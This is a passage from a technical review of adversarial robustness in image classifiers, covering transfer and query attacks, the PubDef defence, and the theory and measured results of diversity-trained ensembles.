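Publication had given attackers white-box access to the baseline. It had led the field while it was secret, but once it was public it kept almost none of its accuracy under the worst attack. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the winning untargeted attack ran MI-FGSM on eight networks together, including the baseline. Attacks also improved between rounds, so publication may not explain the whole fall.

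The ranking rewarded defences that did well on average across all attacks, many of which were weak. Targeted attacks made up 42% of them, and Kurakin and colleagues describe these as much weaker than untargeted ones. A real attacker would choose whichever attack worked best. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning entry, which put a network trained to remove adversarial changes in front of each of four classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained. This entry had the highest average score, but its score fell to 11.8% against one attack.

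The entry in 24th place had the highest worst-case accuracy. It perturbed each image at random before passing it to the published network, and it kept at least 53.6% accuracy even against attacks crafted on that network. But no attacker in the contest had prepared for that perturbation. Random resizing and padding also did well in the contest, yet Athalye and colleagues later broke that defence completely.

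### Better transfer attacks

Transfer attacks kept improving after the competition. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, exploited a common feature of modern networks. A ResNet consists of blocks, and a skip connection adds each block's input to its output:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$$

When an attacker computes the gradient, backpropagation multiplies it by $1 + f'_{i+1}$ at each block, where the 1 comes from the skip connection. The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) of Wu and colleagues multiplies by $1 + \gamma f'_{i+1}$ instead, with $\gamma$ below 1, so a larger share of the gradient comes from the skip connections. Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections carry more low-level information, which other networks are likely to use too.

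They crafted examples at 16/255 on three undefended surrogates together: two ResNets and a DenseNet, which has many more skip connections. One target was Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2, which is a single network, although Wu and colleagues list it as an ensemble of three. The table compares attack success rates on that network and on an undefended network of the same design. DI is input diversity, and translation invariance (TI) averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

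| Attack | Undefended Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.9% | 23.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 76.5% | 39.3% |
| DI | 81.1% | 46.4% |
| TI | 56.8% | 66.2% |
| DI and SGM | 88.3% | – |
| TI and SGM | – | 77.8% |

With the same surrogates and target, changing the attack algorithm raised the success rate from 23.5% to 77.8%. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge this result in a 2020 update to their paper, where they put their best network's accuracy at 22%. They maintain that ensemble training still helps, and the best attack in the table did succeed somewhat more often against the undefended network. TI was an exception that succeeded more often against the trained network, but Wu and colleagues gave it 20 steps against trained networks and only 10 against undefended ones.

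By then, other researchers had made multi-step adversarial training work on ImageNet. In their update, Tramèr and colleagues call this method the best against both white-box and black-box attackers and say it supersedes their own.

### PubDef and its game

PubDef isn't designed to resist white-box attacks. The attacker it defends against can download every public model for the task and run any known transfer attack on them, but can't train or fine-tune a model or query the target repeatedly. The target's parameters and training set are secret.

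Under these assumptions, the attacker has a finite list of options, each pairing a public model with an attack algorithm. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the defender tries to maximize accuracy and the attacker tries to minimize it.

The simple version used four public CIFAR-10 models and one attack algorithm, PGD, so the attacker had four options. The defender also had four, each a network trained to resist transfer attacks from one of the public models. Measuring every defence against every attack gave a four-by-four table of accuracies, called the payoff matrix. Accuracy was highest where the defender had trained against the attack in use.

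Neither side should be predictable in such a game. Suppose there are only two attacks and two defences, and accuracy is 95% when they match and 50% when they don't. A defender who always deploys the same network gets 50%, because the attacker picks the attack that doesn't match it, while one who chooses between the two at random averages 72.5% whatever the attacker does. This is the equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. For the real four-by-four table, the equilibrium accuracy was 73.0%.

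The defender can do better by training one network against all four attacks:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(f_\theta(x_i), y)\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the image that attack $i$ makes from $x$, and $\pi_i$ is the weight the defender gives to that attack. With equal weights, the network's accuracy was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against the four attacks. An attacker who knows these figures and picks the best attack still leaves the network with 90.4% accuracy. The defences against the four attacks are evidently compatible, so a defender does not need to guess which attack will be used and specialise against it.

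No efficient method is known for finding the equilibrium of this second game, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried several ways of setting the weights. Picking one attack at random for each training step worked about as well as any other method they tried.

Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the images $x_i$ don't depend on $\theta$, so the program can generate them all before training begins. Generating them takes as much computation as 16 epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training, and each PubDef epoch takes a fifth as much as an adversarial training epoch. A 50-epoch run therefore takes as much computation as 26 epochs of adversarial training. But the training doesn't train the network to be correct at any other point within the perturbation budget.

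### Choosing the source models

Training against every public model would be expensive, so Sitawarin and colleagues looked for a small set to stand for the rest. They found that what mattered most was how a public model had been trained, and they sorted the models into four groups:

- ordinary training
- adversarial training with a cap on the change to each pixel value ($\ell_\infty$)
- adversarial training with a cap on the overall length of the change ($\ell_2$)
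- training to withstand corruptions such as noise

They took one model from each group, usually the most robust. They then tested the resulting network against attacks from every public model, and if another model in a group produced a stronger attack, they swapped it in. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, public $\ell_2$ models were hard to find, so they used three groups.

On CIFAR-10, leaving out the ordinary model lowered accuracy under the best attack from 88.6% to 83.4%. Accuracy fell to 80.6% without the $\ell_\infty$ model, 60.1% without the $\ell_2$ model, and 56.9% without the corruption model. Training against all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. Covering each kind of training evidently matters more than the number of models.

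### The test on 264 attacks

For each dataset, Sitawarin and colleagues collected 24 public models, half of them robustly trained, and ran 11 attack algorithms on each. They report accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations. The baseline is the best adversarially trained RobustBench model of the same architecture, a wide ResNet for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, best transfer attack | PubDef, clean | PubDef, best transfer attack |
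|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 68.8% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 32.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 63.0% | 36.2% | 78.5% | 62.3% |

The undefended networks fell to 0% on all three datasets. Their clean accuracy was 96.3% on CIFAR-10 and 80.4% on ImageNet, so PubDef gave up two points or less on either. (On CIFAR-100 it gave up about five.)

PubDef also resisted attacks it had not trained on. The CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD attacks from four models, and its accuracy was 90.3% against the worst of those four attacks and 88.6% against the worst of all 264. On ImageNet, with a slightly different weighting, the figures were 70.6% and 63.0%. Sitawarin and colleagues think transfer examples occupy a small part of the permitted set, so a few of them represent the rest.

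The comparison favors PubDef on two of the datasets. The ImageNet source models include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that appears to be the same network used for comparison. If so, the strongest "transfer" attack on that network was a white-box attack. Its 36.2% accuracy under transfer attacks is close to its 34.96% under white-box AutoAttack. The same seems to be true on CIFAR-100. The test is fair for deciding whether to deploy a public model, because anyone who does so faces this attack. But it underrates adversarial training as a method, because a private network with the same training would probably have kept much more of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network used for comparison was not among the source models, so PubDef's 20-point lead there is more informative.

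The case for PubDef also depends on adversarial training reducing clean accuracy, and that reduction has shrunk for large networks. The top ImageNet entry on RobustBench, which is much larger than a ResNet-50, roughly matches PubDef's accuracy on clean images, and its accuracy under white-box AutoAttack is as high as PubDef's under transfer attacks.

### White-box attackers, queries and better surrogates

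PGD with enough steps reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so an attacker who has the parameters gains everything.

Queries were nearly as damaging. The table gives accuracy under Square Attack, which reads the target's scores.

| | CIFAR-10, 100 queries | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 100 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 36.6% | 0.2% | 49.9% | 17.9% |
| PubDef | 55.2% | 8.8% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
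| Adversarial training | 77.9% | 67.3% | 58.4% | 57.6% |

An attacker who sees only the top label has a harder task. On CIFAR-10, the HopSkipJump attack was limited to 1,000 queries to find the smallest change that fooled each network. On average, it needed a change of about 7 brightness levels per pixel value for the undefended network, 12 for PubDef and 39 for the adversarially trained one.

PubDef is designed to rely on some other measure to stop query attacks. One measure tested with it adds random noise to each input. With the stronger of two noise settings, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries, compared with 78.9% for adversarial training with the same noise. But the noise lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, so its lead over adversarial training on clean images shrank from 10.8 points to 3.9. An attacker with more queries could also repeat each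 one and average out the noise.

Using several surrogates at once did not help the attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues built three sets of four public models and ran all 11 attack algorithms on each set. The best of these attacks left 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, three points more than the best attack using a single surrogate. They did not try the more elaborate ensemble attacks that existed by then, and the history of Ensemble Adversarial Training suggests that the choice of algorithm can matter a great deal.

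Private surrogates are a bigger worry. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could collect images, have people or the target itself label them, and train a new surrogate that might get past PubDef. They did not measure this, but their test of leaving out a group of source models gives some idea of the risk. When PubDef was trained without the corruption-robust models, an attacker using one reduced its accuracy to 56.9%, 12 points below adversarial training. A new kind of surrogate might have a similar effect on the full version. One obvious candidate is a second network trained with PubDef's published code, which the 24 source models did not include. Fenaux and colleagues found that defended surrogates work better against defended models, even if the two defences differ.

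### Which attacker is realistic?

Sitawarin and colleagues call the white-box attacker "unrealistic". Companies can keep parameters secret, return only the top label, limit how often a customer may query the model, and watch for suspicious sequences of queries. None of these measures stops someone from downloading a public model, crafting an image on it and submitting that image once. They expect these transfer attacks to become the most common kind in security-sensitive uses. In some of those uses, such as authentication, a failed attempt may expose the attacker. Slides for *PubDef* call combining defenses a "Swiss cheese" model, in which secrecy stops white-box attacks, monitoring and randomness stop query attacks, and PubDef stops transfer attacks.

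They also argue that few companies will accept a classifier that is ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images in order to resist an attacker who may never appear. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier made a milder version of this argument, treating white-box robustness as the ideal and black-box robustness as a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed systems.

The objection to PubDef is that secrecy can fail, which would leave the model with no protection. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend it only where the parameters can stay secret. They warn that attackers can recover a model from software or devices in users' hands, and cite work on Google's phishing filter and Tesla's Autopilot. The competition shows how much can change when a network becomes public. After a leak, an adversarially trained network would lose some accuracy but still classify many attacked images correctly.

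A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps 60% accuracy under white-box attack, and a share $q$ of attacks comes from people who have the parameters. The two methods do equally well under attack when

$$88.6\,(1-q) = 68.8\,(1-q) + 60\,q$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.25. If fewer than a quarter of attackers have the parameters, PubDef is more accurate under attack, and it is also more accurate on clean images. But leaks don't produce a steady mixture of attackers. Before a leak $q$ is near zero, and after one it may quickly approach 1, possibly without the defender knowing. A defender who can detect a leak and replace the network has much more reason to choose PubDef than one who can't, such as a company whose model runs inside cars it has already sold.

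### Resisting transfer and resisting queries

A transfer attacker has surrogate models, and a query attacker has the target model's outputs. Neither can do everything the other can, so the containment argument can't be used to rank them. It implies only that white-box robust accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two black-box figures. Those figures can be far apart, as with PubDef's CIFAR-10 network, which has 88.6% accuracy under transfer attacks and 8.8% after 1,000 queries.

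*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2026) found that a change that helps against one kind of black-box attack, transfer or query, can hurt against the other. The study used no adversarial training and varied only ordinary settings, chiefly the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. The transfer attack was CWA run on ten surrogates together, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. The table shows results for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

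| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, but the gain came with large losses. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but reduced accuracy under query attacks from 34% to 12% and clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

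Zimmer and Karame's explanation is that a low learning rate leaves the network less smooth, meaning that the slope of its loss changes more sharply between slightly different images. The extended version, *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), compares the targets' gradients with those of a surrogate trained at the default rate. The median cosine was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and approached zero for those trained at low ones. In the linear toy model, the transfer budget is $m/c$, so a lower cosine $c$ raises this budget even if the white-box margin $m$ stays the same.

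A query attacker doesn't depend on this alignment, and sharper curvature may help. Let $c'$ be the rise in loss needed for an error, $g$ the gradient at the image and $\sigma$ the curvature. The smallest successful change $\delta$ then satisfies

$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{c'}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\,\frac{c'^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

More curvature lowers this guaranteed distance, so adversarial examples may lie closer to the image. It doesn't prove that they do.

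Zimmer and Karame derive an upper limit on the probability of transfer and state that this limit falls as the target becomes less smooth. In their formula, however, greater curvature by itself raises the limit, so any fall has to come from the target's gradients becoming less similar to the surrogates'. The benefit therefore depends on the surrogates, and Zimmer and Karame trained all ten of theirs with default settings. An attacker who also trained surrogates at a low learning rate might recover much of the lost success, just as robust surrogates helped against robust targets.

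Some training settings also improve resistance to both transfer and query attacks, so the trade-off is not strict. Zimmer and Karame searched over 100 combinations of learning rate, batch size and two other settings, and found one that gave a single network 51% under transfer and 30% under queries. Both figures were higher than with the default settings, but clean accuracy fell eight points to 87%. The adversarially trained network in their comparison did far better under attack, with 69% under transfer and 68% under queries, and its clean accuracy was 86%. They report that adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU-hours per model.

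## Why might a diverse ensemble resist transfer attacks?

The defences described so far protect a single network, so a transfer attack succeeds if its altered image fools that network. If an ensemble decides by majority vote, the image has to fool more than half the members. When the members fail on different images, few images will fool enough of them at once.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, make this argument geometrically. Each member has a set of directions in which a small change to the image causes an error, and a change that fools the ensemble must lie where several members' sets overlap. If training shrinks the overlap, fewer directions work against the ensemble. Kariyappa and Qureshi infer that an attack crafted on a surrogate model is then less likely to fool the ensemble.

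A simple calculation shows the possible gain. Suppose a transfer attack fools each of three members with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It wins the vote if it fools exactly two members or all three:

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216$$

If an attack fools each member independently 30% of the time, it fools a majority of three members 21.6% of the time, a majority of five 16.3%, and a majority of eleven 7.8%. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general bound for an odd number $K$ of independent members. If the attack fools each member with probability at most $p < 1/2$, it wins the vote with probability at most $\big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^K$, which shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows.

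If an attack fools each member independently with probability $p$ above 1/2, majority voting raises its success rate. At $p = 0.7$, for example, the attack fools a majority vote of three with probability 0.784. The best attack in the 2026 benchmark fooled undefended transformers more than 90% of the time at a perturbation budget of 16/255, so a vote among such models would not help at that budget.

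An ensemble is more robust when its members fail on separate images than when they fail independently. If each of three members fails on a separate 30% of the images, at most one member fails on any image, so the attacker never wins a majority vote.

### What correlation does to the gain

Members that learn from the same kind of data tend to fail together. As a simple model, suppose that with probability $\rho$ the members share one fate, so the attack fools either all of them (with probability 0.3) or none. Otherwise they fail independently. The correlation between any two members' failures is then exactly $\rho$, and the attack's success rate is:

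| Correlation | 3 members | 11 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 7.8% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 23.7% | 13.4% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 25.8% | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, three members lower the success rate by only about four percentage points, and no number of members brings it below 15%.

Failures can be correlated even if the members have nothing in common, because some images are easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack fools each of three members with probability 0.1 on half of the images and 0.5 on the other half, independently for any given image. Each member fails 30% of the time overall, but the attack fools the majority vote on 26.4% of images, compared with 21.6% if every image were equally easy to attack.

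The correlation between pairs of members' failures doesn't determine how often an attack fools the ensemble either. If an attack fools exactly two of three members on 45% of the images, each pair equally often, and fools none on the rest, then each member fails on 30% of the images and the correlation is only 0.29. The majority vote is still wrong on 45% of the images, so the ensemble does worse than any of its members.

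Hsu and colleagues prove a second bound that covers such cases. As the number of members grows, their upper limit on the attacker's success approaches

$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{(1/2 - p)^2}{p(1-p)\,\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is now the largest correlation between any two members. With $p = 0.3$, the limit is 5% at a correlation of 0.01 and 72% at 0.5. The bound therefore guarantees a benefit only when correlation is very low. At 0.5 it is compatible with the 15% in the table and also with much worse results.

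Testing an ensemble's members one at a time does not reveal how correlated they are. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, estimated how many altered versions of an image an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models, counting a model as fooled if at least one version works on it. On MNIST, a pool with varied architectures and training needed substantially more versions than a pool whose members differed only in their initial weights. The researchers then trained 20 varied classifiers on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single teacher network. This substantially reduced the number of versions needed to fool 85% of the pool, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before.

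### Transfer between members and transfer from outside

Research on ensembles often uses "transfer" to mean either transfer between members, where an example crafted on one member also fools another, or transfer from an outside surrogate to the whole ensemble, which a black-box attacker needs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) bases its case for diversity on transfer between members. It argues that if members disagree about which wrong classes are plausible, adversarial examples should transfer less among them, and the ensemble should be more robust.

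Low transfer between members helps against an attacker who has a copy of one. Hsu and colleagues show that two models' error rates on a set of attacked inputs can differ by at most the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. A second model can therefore escape an attack on the first only where the two disagree. They attacked the best of many decision trees with nearly equal accuracy, and the trees that disagreed with it most on clean data kept the highest accuracy on the attacked data. They suggest keeping such alternatives ready and switching to one when someone discovers an attack.

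An outside attacker crafts adversarial images on a surrogate model that isn't part of the ensemble. Those images may exploit a weakness that all the members share, even if images crafted on any one member mostly exploit weaknesses peculiar to that member.

Kariyappa and Qureshi first measured how well attacks built on outside models transfer to ordinary ensembles. Each target averaged five networks with the same architecture, and the attacker trained another five with that architecture on the same data. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, the strongest attack reduced one CIFAR-10 ensemble from 85.1% accuracy to 8.8%, and another from 88.9% to 8.6%. Averaging five separately trained networks of the same architecture evidently gives almost no protection against an attacker who can train five more, although many real attackers would not know the architecture and training data,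 as this one did. Combining different kinds of model does not guarantee protection either. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues tested an ensemble that took a vote among five kinds of classifier, and it misclassified 44% of transferred examples.

### The toy model with several members

The linear toy model, again only an illustration, shows why the two kinds of transfer can come apart. Let the ensemble average the outputs of $K$ members. Each has the same margin $m$ and a gradient $g_i$ of length one, and any two gradients have cosine $r$. The average lead for the correct class is then

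$$\bar h(\delta) = m - \bar g \cdot \delta, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i$$

A white-box attacker moves along $\bar g$. Its squared length is $(1+(K-1)r)/K$, because the parts of the gradients that differ partly cancel in the average. The attacker therefore needs an $\ell_2$ budget of

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{\big(1+(K-1)r\big)/K}}$$

For three members, the budget is $1.73m$ if the gradients are perpendicular and $1.22m$ if their pairwise cosine $r$ is 0.5. As the number of members $K$ grows, the budget tends to $m/\sqrt{r}$.

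If an outside surrogate's gradient has the same cosine $r$ with every member's gradient, a step along it lowers every member's lead, and therefore the average lead, by the same amount. The transfer attacker needs a budget of $m/r$, as with a single target, whatever $K$ is, so adding members doesn't by itself stop outside transfer. The table gives the budgets for $r = 0.5$, and the columns for several surrogates use the formula from the single-target case.

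| Members | White-box attacker | One outside surrogate | Three outside surrogates | Unlimited outside surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $m$ | $2m$ | $1.63m$ | $1.41m$ |
| 3 | $1.22m$ | $2m$ | $1.63m$ | $1.41m$ |
| 10 | $1.35m$ | $2m$ | $1.63m$ | $1.41m$ |
| Unlimited | $1.41m$ | $2m$ | $1.63m$ | $1.41m$ |

Adding members to an ensemble makes white-box attacks harder but does not change the difficulty of transfer attacks. With enough members and enough surrogate models, a black-box attacker can do as well as a white-box attacker, because averaging many members leaves only the vulnerabilities they share, and attacking many surrogates together finds those same vulnerabilities.

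This result assumes that surrogates resemble the members as much as the members resemble each other. If the surrogate's cosine with each member is $q$ instead of $r$, the attacker needs $m/q$. To resist outside transfer, a defender therefore has to break the assumption by lowering $q$.

Making members differ from each other limits $q$ only loosely. No direction can have a cosine above $1/\sqrt{K}$ with all of $K$ perpendicular gradients, so three perpendicular members guarantee a transfer budget of at least $1.73m$. But on CIFAR-10, Zimmer and Karame measured a median cosine of about 0.25 between separately trained networks, which gives a transfer budget of about $4m$. Guaranteeing a larger budget would take more than 16 perpendicular members. In this model, a small diverse ensemble resists outside surrogates mainly because its training moved the members away from what ordinary networks learn.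 An attacker could respond by training surrogates the same way.

Diversity also helps the attacker, since more diverse surrogates produce attacks that transfer better. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory relating the error of a transfer attack to how vulnerable and how diverse its surrogates are. Hsu and colleagues describe their work as the defender's side of this result.

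### Uneven members, voting and averaging

Members will resemble a surrogate to different degrees, so the rule for combining their outputs matters. Suppose a surrogate has cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 with three members. Under averaging, the mean cosine is 0.3 and the attacker needs a budget of $3.3m$. Under majority vote, the attacker has to fool two members, so the budget depends on the second-highest cosine and is $5m$. One member that closely resembles public models can therefore make an averaging ensemble easier to fool, but fooling that member alone does not change a majority vote. With cosines of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, averaging still requires $3.3m$, but the majority vote fails at $2.5m$.

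The attacker's choice of surrogates therefore matters. In their 2024 scaling study, Liu and colleagues found that when they used only a few surrogates, success rates varied widely depending on which models they picked.

A white-box attacker facing a majority vote of three models can target the two that are easiest to fool together. If the models' gradients are perpendicular, this takes a perturbation of size $1.41m$, compared with $1.73m$ for an ensemble that averages the three models' outputs.

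*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes a stricter goal, that no perturbation should lower every member's confidence at once. It rates an ensemble by the size of the set of directions that lower every member's confidence. In the toy model with three members, half of all directions lower every member's lead if the gradients coincide. The share falls to a quarter if the cosine between each pair of gradients is 0.5, and to an eighth if they are perpendicular. It falls to zero if the cosine is −0.5, because the three gradients then cancel out.

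Linear members can't reach that ideal and remain useful, because if their gradients cancel, their average gives the same output for every image. Networks might reach it near particular images, because their gradients vary from image to image. The rating also weights all directions equally, but an attacker with a good surrogate doesn't choose a direction at random. The remaining eighth of directions includes the one in which all the members are weak.

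### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

Unlike a linear model's gradient, a network's gradient changes from point to point. *TRS* (2021) points out that two networks' decision boundaries can run arbitrarily close together and still be perpendicular almost everywhere. For example, the boundaries could zigzag along the same path, with one rising wherever the other falls, and an attack that crosses the path would fool both networks.

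To rule this out, *TRS* requires both models to be smooth. A model is $\beta$-smooth if moving the image by a distance $d$ changes the gradient of the loss by at most $\beta d$. The paper then bounds the probability that an attack transfers from a surrogate $F$ to a target $G$. For a targeted attack, transfer means that both models classify the clean image correctly and both give the attacker's chosen label to the altered one. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the upper bound is

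$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\Big(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\Big) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

- $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean images.
- $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's label on any clean image.
- $B$ is an upper limit on the length of either model's gradient.
- $\overline{S}$ is the highest cosine between the two gradients at any input.

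The bound holds only when the denominator is positive, so it applies only to small perturbation budgets. The best direction for a perturbation that must align with two gradients bisects the angle between them, and the square root is the cosine of half that angle.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average losses are 0.1 each, $\ell_{\min}$ is 5 and $\varepsilon B$ is 2. If both models are linear, so that $\beta$ is zero, the bound is 20% for identical gradients and 12.6% for perpendicular ones. If the curvature term $\beta\varepsilon^2$ is 0.5, the bound for perpendicular gradients rises to 18.4%, which erases most of the reduction from 20%.

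*TRS* also gives a lower bound of the form $C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$, where $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine at any input, so models with similar gradients must share some adversarial examples. This guarantee is weak because, for almost any accurate target, the constants in the theorem make $k$ at least $\sqrt{2}$ times $C$, and the bound is then above zero only if $\underline{S}$ exceeds 0.5. Ordinary networks typically have cosines well below that, yet attacks still transfer between them.

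An experiment in the same paper supports the main point about smoothness. An ensemble trained only to make its members' gradients perpendicular kept 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box single-step attack at a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. Under 50-step PGD at half that budget, its accuracy fell to 0%. When the training also penalised large gradients around each image, a practical stand-in for smoothness, accuracy under the same PGD attack was 50.5%.

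Both bounds apply to any two models, so they cover transfer between ensemble members and transfer from an outside surrogate. Between members, the defender can use training to influence the smoothness of both models and the cosine between their gradients. When the attack comes from outside, the defender can still make the target smooth, but the attacker chooses the surrogate. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reworks the lower bound from the attacker's side and finds that a smoother surrogate with more similar gradients raises the guaranteed rate of transfer. This may help explain why Jiang and Chen's lightly robust surrogates transferred so well.

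The cosines and the smoothness constant are also extremes over all possible inputs. Training can penalise them only at and near the training images, so the theorems motivate the training method but do not certify the ensembles it produces.

### Theories of the ensemble's own loss

Two other theoretical papers analyze when an ensemble does better than its members, but neither includes a surrogate from outside the ensemble. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, note that adversarial training flattens the loss, which makes it harder for a network to separate two similar images from different classes. They call these ambiguous pairs and prove that, on average, two networks combined make fewer errors on them than one network. The result holds whether the ensemble averages the two outputs or takes the higher score for each class.

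The proof assumes that the networks are fully connected, with limited curvature and well-behaved weights. It also assumes that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, each network gets one image of a pair right with a high score and the other wrong with a lower score. This second assumption is why combining the networks works. If one member gives the correct class a probability of 0.70 and the other gives it 0.45, the average is 0.575, so the ensemble still classifies the image correctly. The theorem does not cover a confidently wrong member, an ensemble of more than two, or an attacker who designs the image to fool both members.

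In *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose defining diversity as the average of the members' worst-case losses, each under the strongest attack on that member, minus the ensemble's worst-case loss under a single attack. They prove that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for two networks, so no efficient method is known or expected.

They then replace each network with its linear approximation around the image. For squared loss, the worst-case loss of a linear function $f$ with correct output $y$ is $(|f-y| + \varepsilon\|\nabla f\|)^2$. The norm of the gradient $\nabla f$ depends on the kind of budget. Expanding the square for each member and for the ensemble gives

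$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - D_{\text{pred}} - \varepsilon^2 D_{\text{grad}} - 2\varepsilon D_{\text{cross}}$$

$D_{\text{pred}}$ measures the spread of the members' outputs around their mean on the clean image. $D_{\text{grad}}$ is the average squared length of the members' gradients minus the squared length of the ensemble's gradient. $D_{\text{cross}}$ is the corresponding difference for gradient length multiplied by error. Guo and colleagues derive a similar split for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.

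In the toy model, $D_{\text{grad}}$ equals $(1-r)(K-1)/K$ under an $\ell_2$ budget, so it grows as the ensemble gains members, even if their cosine stays the same. Guo and colleagues observed this pattern on two classes of CIFAR-10. As they increased the ensemble from two networks to twelve, its worst-case loss kept falling, while the average cosine and average member loss hardly changed.

Many earlier methods minimise the average cosine, which doesn't account for gradient lengths or outputs. Guo and colleagues show that these matter too by constructing two pairs of linear models with the same cosine (about −0.45) and the same average member loss. The worst-case ensemble loss is 8 for one pair and about 7.2 for the other, a modest difference.

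The formula does not show that raising diversity makes an ensemble more robust. Longer member gradients raise $D_{\text{grad}}$, but they also raise the average member loss, and the two effects can cancel exactly. The gradient terms matter most at large budgets, where a linear approximation is least reliable, and Guo and colleagues leave higher-order versions as an open problem. Their ensemble loss also describes a white-box attacker who knows every member. It is an upper bound on the damage that attacks from an outside surrogate can do within the same budget, but it can't be used to tell whether those attacks would fool the ensemble easily or rarely.

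## How are ensembles trained to be diverse, and how much robustness results?

Theory does not settle how much diversity improves robustness, so researchers must measure it. Four training methods are the usual baselines. ADP makes an ensemble's members disagree about which wrong classes are plausible, and GAL makes their gradients point in different directions. DVERGE trains each member to resist image changes that fool the others. TRS makes the members' gradients perpendicular and also keeps them small around each training image.

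*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that makes the methods comparable. Each ensemble averages the class probabilities of several ResNet-20s (small 20-layer networks) and classifies 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the transfer attack, Yang and colleagues trained three ordinary ensembles as surrogates and made 30 adversarial versions of each image with momentum PGD, DI and SGM. An image counts as correct only if the ensemble classifies all 30 versions correctly. The white-box attack is 50-step PGD with five random starts. *TRS* repeats the test with slightly different attacks, and its figures for the three earlier methods are within about two points of those in *DVERGE*.

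The table gives accuracy for ensembles of three. The first and last rows come from Yang and colleagues, and the others from *TRS*. Budgets are fractions of the full brightness range, so 0.01 is about 2.5/255 and 0.02 is about 5/255.

| Training | Clean | Transfer, 0.01 | White-box, 0.01 | Transfer, 0.02 | White-box, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 9.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 91.6% | 20.7% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
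| GAL | 88.3% | 74.6% | 8.3% | 58.9% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 83.3% | 37.1% | 69.0% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 82.3% | 50.5% | 76.1% | 15.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 76.3% | 69.1% | 74.8% | 59.2% |

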